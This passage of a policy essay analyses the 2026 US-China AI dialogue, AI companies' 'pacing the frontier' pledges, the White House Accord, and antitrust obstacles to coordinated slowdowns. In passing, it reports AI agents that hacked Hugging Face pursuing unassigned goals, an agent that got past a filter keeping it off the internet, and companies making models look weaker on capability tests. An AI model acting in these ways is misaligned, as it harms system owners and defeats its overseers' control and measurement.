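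Some warn that officials may accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that attitude corresponds to an enmity of at least 1. Deterrence is least reliable against a government that thinks this way, because such a government will take almost any risk to avoid losing.

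### What each side has to assume

| Assumption | Who needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can keep a large lead | Supporters | Mixed: China is behind in chips but may catch up in AI |
| The leader will spend its lead on safety | Supporters | Weak: no government has committed itself to this |
| One project will replace the competing labs | Supporters | None yet: the Genesis Mission works with several at once |
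| China is not already racing for superintelligence | Opponents who fear provoking China | Some, mostly from what China says and does in public |
| An American project would make China race | Opponents who fear provoking China | Indirect: China is responding to chip limits |
| Rivals can see a project and damage it | Supporters of deterrence | Plausible while training needs huge data centres |

American officials disagree with some outside experts about America's lead over China in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks America is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.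 Theft could also erase a lead, and it was common in the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy of early nuclear weapons programmes, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people connected with the United States created and promoted almost all the talk of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government thinks it must help them win. China's AI Plus plan, which sets targets for adoption, is consistent with their argument about China.

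This evidence is useful but limited, because a government racing in secret would look much the same from outside. Chinese companies also compete hard to build capable AI, whatever their government's aims, and a commercial race could become a national one. Still, the United States has overestimated a rival before, when it feared a German atomic bomb.

The best evidence on how China would react to a foreign superintelligence project comes from chips. The United States licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is not the company's most advanced. Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry. Limits meant to preserve an American lead may therefore be encouraging China to become self-sufficient. But China is reacting to lost supplies, and a country might react differently to a superintelligence project.

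The case for a single project is weaker than the case against it, mainly because the case for it depends on more things going right. The United States would have to gain a lead, keep it without provoking an attack and then choose to slow down. A larger lead would be worth having if the United States could get it without provoking much more hostility, for example through better protection against theft.

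### Joint projects and shared research

Countries could instead develop advanced AI together. Some writers propose a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. Such a centre would end the competition between its members if it had a monopoly on the most capable AI, but it would be one more competitor if countries kept their own projects.

A similar plan for atomic energy failed in 1946. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first. AI raises the same question of who gives up an advantage first, and AI work is harder to inspect than nuclear work because software is easy to copy and hide. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods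 will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available computers, so even a monopoly based on control of chips might not last.

They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Suppose two countries each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control AI before either uses it. The country that finishes first has a 50 percent chance of knowing how to control its AI if they keep their results secret, and a 75 percent chance if they share them.

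The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. A government can also share this kind of research without waiting for an agreement or requiring inspections.

The main difficulty is deciding what to share. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which could help an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Shared safety research could also encourage both countries to go faster, as it does for the labs in Gan's model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that countries would contribute equally, though their experience with the games convinced them that coordinating safety research could be critical. Unequal contributions matter less here than in most joint projects, because a country that pays for a safety method still benefits when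 its rival uses it.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

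When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI that would meet by November, Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

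The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the governments would share. In November Bessent said they were still setting it up. He also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced AI before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

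On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It says Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but WGCU reports that he did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

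The promise about military operations goes further than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a drone or a command centre cannot tell how much its software decides. The word "major" also allows small automated attacks, which could grow into large ones. Both governments have their own reasons to keep generals in charge of wars, so they gave up little by agreeing.

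None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition, and he wants American labs to keep their lead. The dialogue is therefore not a common rule, but it could reduce the risk of war if it stops one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The incident channel looks like the most practical part. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A swarm of agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A warning that the agents were acting on their own could prevent retaliation if the other government believed it.

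However, a government can only warn another about an accident it knows about. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

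## Agreements between AI companies on safety and pace

Neither the American nor the Chinese government limits how fast its companies may develop AI. During 2026 the heads of the leading American companies said they wanted to slow down and began looking for a way to do it together. By December they had agreed on several kinds of inspection, but not on any limit to their speed.

### The call to pace the frontier

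In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter on "pacing the frontier". The letter did not commit the companies to anything. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which sped up progress, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of AI agents could pursue goals nobody had given it. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

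Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian countries. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

The only commitment was in the first step, in which Anthropic promised to give evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as an employee. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Similarly, some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The second step required the other companies to take part, and Amodei admitted that some of it was "legally challenging" without government support. According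 to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he wanted a waiver from competition law so that the companies could agree on limits.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind offered approval but no commitment. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the companies named a model it would delay or said how long a slowdown should last.

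Evaluators could still make a later agreement on speed easier to keep by exposing cheating. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by November. But the AI blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious gap because an evaluator who cannot see a company's best research methods may not notice that the company is speeding up.

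### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It looks especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
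- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The companies will also meet to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The outside auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company could therefore set itself an easy standard and pass an honest audit.

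Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". It creates no new legal duties or penalties, though a company that advertised audits it had not carried out might face an ordinary claim for deceiving customers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

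The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a change of direction. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Under the Accord, companies mostly examine their own models, though its text says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton to lead it (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Force coordinates federal AI policy and must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Operation Warp Speed, it has a named leader and works across departments, but it has no product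 to deliver. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it is unlikely to limit the pace of development.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all addressed the subject again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, describes their statements and notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

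The most detailed statement was a second essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a federal law, whose five parts UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarise:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
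- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab.
- A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.
- A regulator could stop a lab from training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards were not good enough.

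The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. If a hypothetical lab trained a new model every 120 days, each model could help develop its successor for all 120 days without a rule. A 60-day wait would halve that time, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 30 days. The lab could still use its older models during the wait, so it would slow down less than these figures suggest. The AI Futures Project's stricter proposal, a ban on using models less than nine months old, would keep this lab's research two or three generations behind its newest model.

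Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which leaves 106 of the 120 days in this example. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work.

OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it does what people want. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

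To measure capability they suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ to the *N* words that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives one word a probability of 1 in 2 and the next a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it had given both 1 in 10.

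Perplexity takes few resources to measure, and a company would struggle to make a weak model score well. But a company trying to stay below a threshold would want its model to look weaker than it is, which is much easier to arrange. The score also depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so companies would need a common method. And a lab can make a finished model much more useful without changing its perplexity, by giving it tools or more computation for each answer. OpenAI has published its perplexity results over time, which gives rivals a little of the information that an agreement would require.

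Google DeepMind committed to the least. Hassabis supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Ya Libnan also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, as seeing "no path forward without regulation", but Microsoft did not sign the Accord.

Inspectors have to be able to check compliance with any limit on the speed of AI development. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one running an existing model to answer users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so an agreement on speed depends heavily on how much the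 companies let them see.

### What the companies held back in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what one would expect from the game between two firms when there is no common rule. In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, so it would not have to slow down if even one refused.

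Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held some things back during the year:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
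| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced when it shelved the release |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

Postponing a release protects the public from a model but may not slow the race, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. Postponing training slows the company down, unless it catches up later.

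Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause followed an incident in which an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. A company has its own reasons to stop after such an incident, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost" but does not say how large it was.

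Anthropic's November delay is the best example of unilateral restraint, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. It moved dozens of engineers from developing capabilities to safety and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

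Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's figures, if three labs were level, finishing six weeks late would lower one lab's chance of winning from 33 to about 31 percent. That loss is noticeable, but a company that had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market can survive it.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when training starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, where a false statement could have led to legal trouble. In the prospectus, dated 26 October, a month before the essay, the company told investors that it had put off the training run for more than a month. It also warned them that safety measures might slow it relative to its competitors.

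Staff may also be pushing for restraint. Ya Libnan cites Axios reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Both companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding ability.

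Google must have started work on those models before it could have known of Anthropic's delay, and it might have released them on the same days anyway, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Nobody outside the companies can see how much computing power they put into research, so outsiders also cannot confirm Gan's prediction that rivals slow down slightly when one lab holds back. The record does show that a company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but it contains no example of a company accepting a delay of many months while its rivals carried on.

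### What competition law allows

US antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to slow down has not made an agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful if Anthropic chose it independently.

Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Agreements to share safety findings usually pass. If three labs exchange a method for detecting when an AI is deceiving its users, all three can sell a better product, and each still sets its own prices and release dates. The agreement is more likely to fail if the labs also exchange their prices or plans for unreleased products, because this makes it easier for them to stop competing.

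An agreement to slow down is much more suspect under antitrust law. Suppose three labs each plan to release a better model in March and agree to wait until September. Customers go six months without the better models, and each lab can keep charging for its old one without fearing that the others will undercut it. Courts treat plain agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without examining their effects in detail.

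The labs would answer that the delay makes AI safer. In the 1970s, American engineers' professional society used a similar argument to defend its ban on members competing on price, saying that the cheapest bid might produce a dangerous building. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

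Even an agreement about safety research can restrict competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem. They settled without admitting the charge and promised not to make such an agreement in future.

A shared safety test falls between these cases. If the labs agree not to release a model until it passes the test, a fast and careful lab can still get ahead, which it could not do if they agreed to release nothing before September. An agreement on a test therefore has a much better chance of being found lawful under the rule of reason, provided that the test measures safety.

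In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see what the other is doing and would respond if it sped up. Economists explain secret price-fixing in much the same way. So if AI labs shared information to help them slow down without a law, a court could see that openness as a means of running a cartel.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that work together some protection from antitrust law. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research, joint production and some work on technical standards by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government of their venture also pay only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they lose a private antitrust lawsuit over what they disclosed. A joint laboratory for safety research would fit this law well. But the law's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements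 that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, so the law would not cover a promise by each company to do less research on capability.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The process has several steps:

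1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that there may be a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials consult the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then develop the agreement with the companies in meetings that the government supervises.
3. The attorney general finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

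A company that then follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust lawsuits. It has to prove that it acted within the agreement, and the defence fails if the company's real purpose was to break the law. The government used section 708 in August 2020 to let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow down a technology would be new, and a court might doubt that a slowdown serves national defence. Trump's signature on the Accord does not give this protection by itself, because section 708 requires all these steps.

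*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the business lobby the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether AI companies need a new exemption from antitrust law to agree on a slower rollout. Most opposed one and thought the rule of reason could deal with genuine safety cooperation, though many wanted the authorities to explain how they would apply it. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer reassures the company about government action but does not prevent customers from suing.

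One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought that relying on the rule of reason might go too far, because it could invite officials to trade off competition against safety, which they are not qualified to do. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The panel is small and selected. Its objections apply mainly to private agreements. A law that made every lab wait would not require an agreement between the labs, and companies are free to campaign for such a law together.

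### The lawsuit over pacing

Nine days after Amodei's first essay, the Associated Press reported an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. They claim that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged victims include paying subscribers.

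The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Here the companies' leaders publicly endorsed the same proposal within days. However, endorsing a proposal is different from promising to carry it out, and Amodei had written that parts of it would need the government's support.

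Plaintiffs also have to show harm. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers for three months (invented numbers). The loss would be $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. But as of September no company had named a model that it would delay. That vagueness makes the pledges weak as a safety measure, but it also gives the companies a good defence in court, because plaintiffs would have little harm to measure.

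It is unclear how far the case had progressed by December. Even an unsuccessful suit could make company lawyers wary of any agreement more specific than the Accord. The plaintiffs may also cite the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn as evidence of coordination, and the companies would then have to argue that each had decided alone.

### Who would gain from a law

Amodei and Altman both argue that companies that take more care should not lose ground to those that take less. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. Amodei concludes that only a law can make every company comply. The nine vaccine makers that promised to wait for their trial results had a regulator, the FDA, that could refuse a rival's product, but AI companies have no regulator with that power.

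David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He says audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for instance, would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 40 percent for one with $50 million. In September, Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to "a Trojan horse".

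A law could meet this objection by exempting small models. Supporters of stricter rules reply in Ya Libnan that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker that if the rules cover only the largest labs, those labs will help to write them and can keep newcomers out of the top group. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut down an AI system.

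The accusation of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory audits favour the biggest companies, which spend the least on them relative to revenue. The waiting period falls most heavily on the leaders, because the company with the best model loses the most by not using it, while a start-up with no frontier model loses nothing. Keeping newcomers out would also make a race safer in most of the models described earlier, so a law could benefit both the public and the companies that asked for it. Customers would face higher prices or less choice as a result.

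Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might then build the technology first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a national law could not slow the American companies for long without giving up that lead. He hopes to preserve the lead by restricting chip exports.

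Voluntary measures also risk taking the place of a law. Politicians and the companies that signed the Accord can point to it as proof that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Amodei himself has written, as Zvi quotes, that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm caused by their negligence. In September, though, he argued for voluntary standards on the grounds that laws take time and AI is moving quickly (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Voluntary standards and legislation can work together if the standards become a first draft of the law.

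A law became more likely in November, when the Democrats won large victories in the midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. At the end of the month, lawmakers were negotiating over three bills that Amodei supports and might add them to a defence bill due to pass by the end of the year. All three would tighten controls on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips, but none would limit how fast American companies develop AI.
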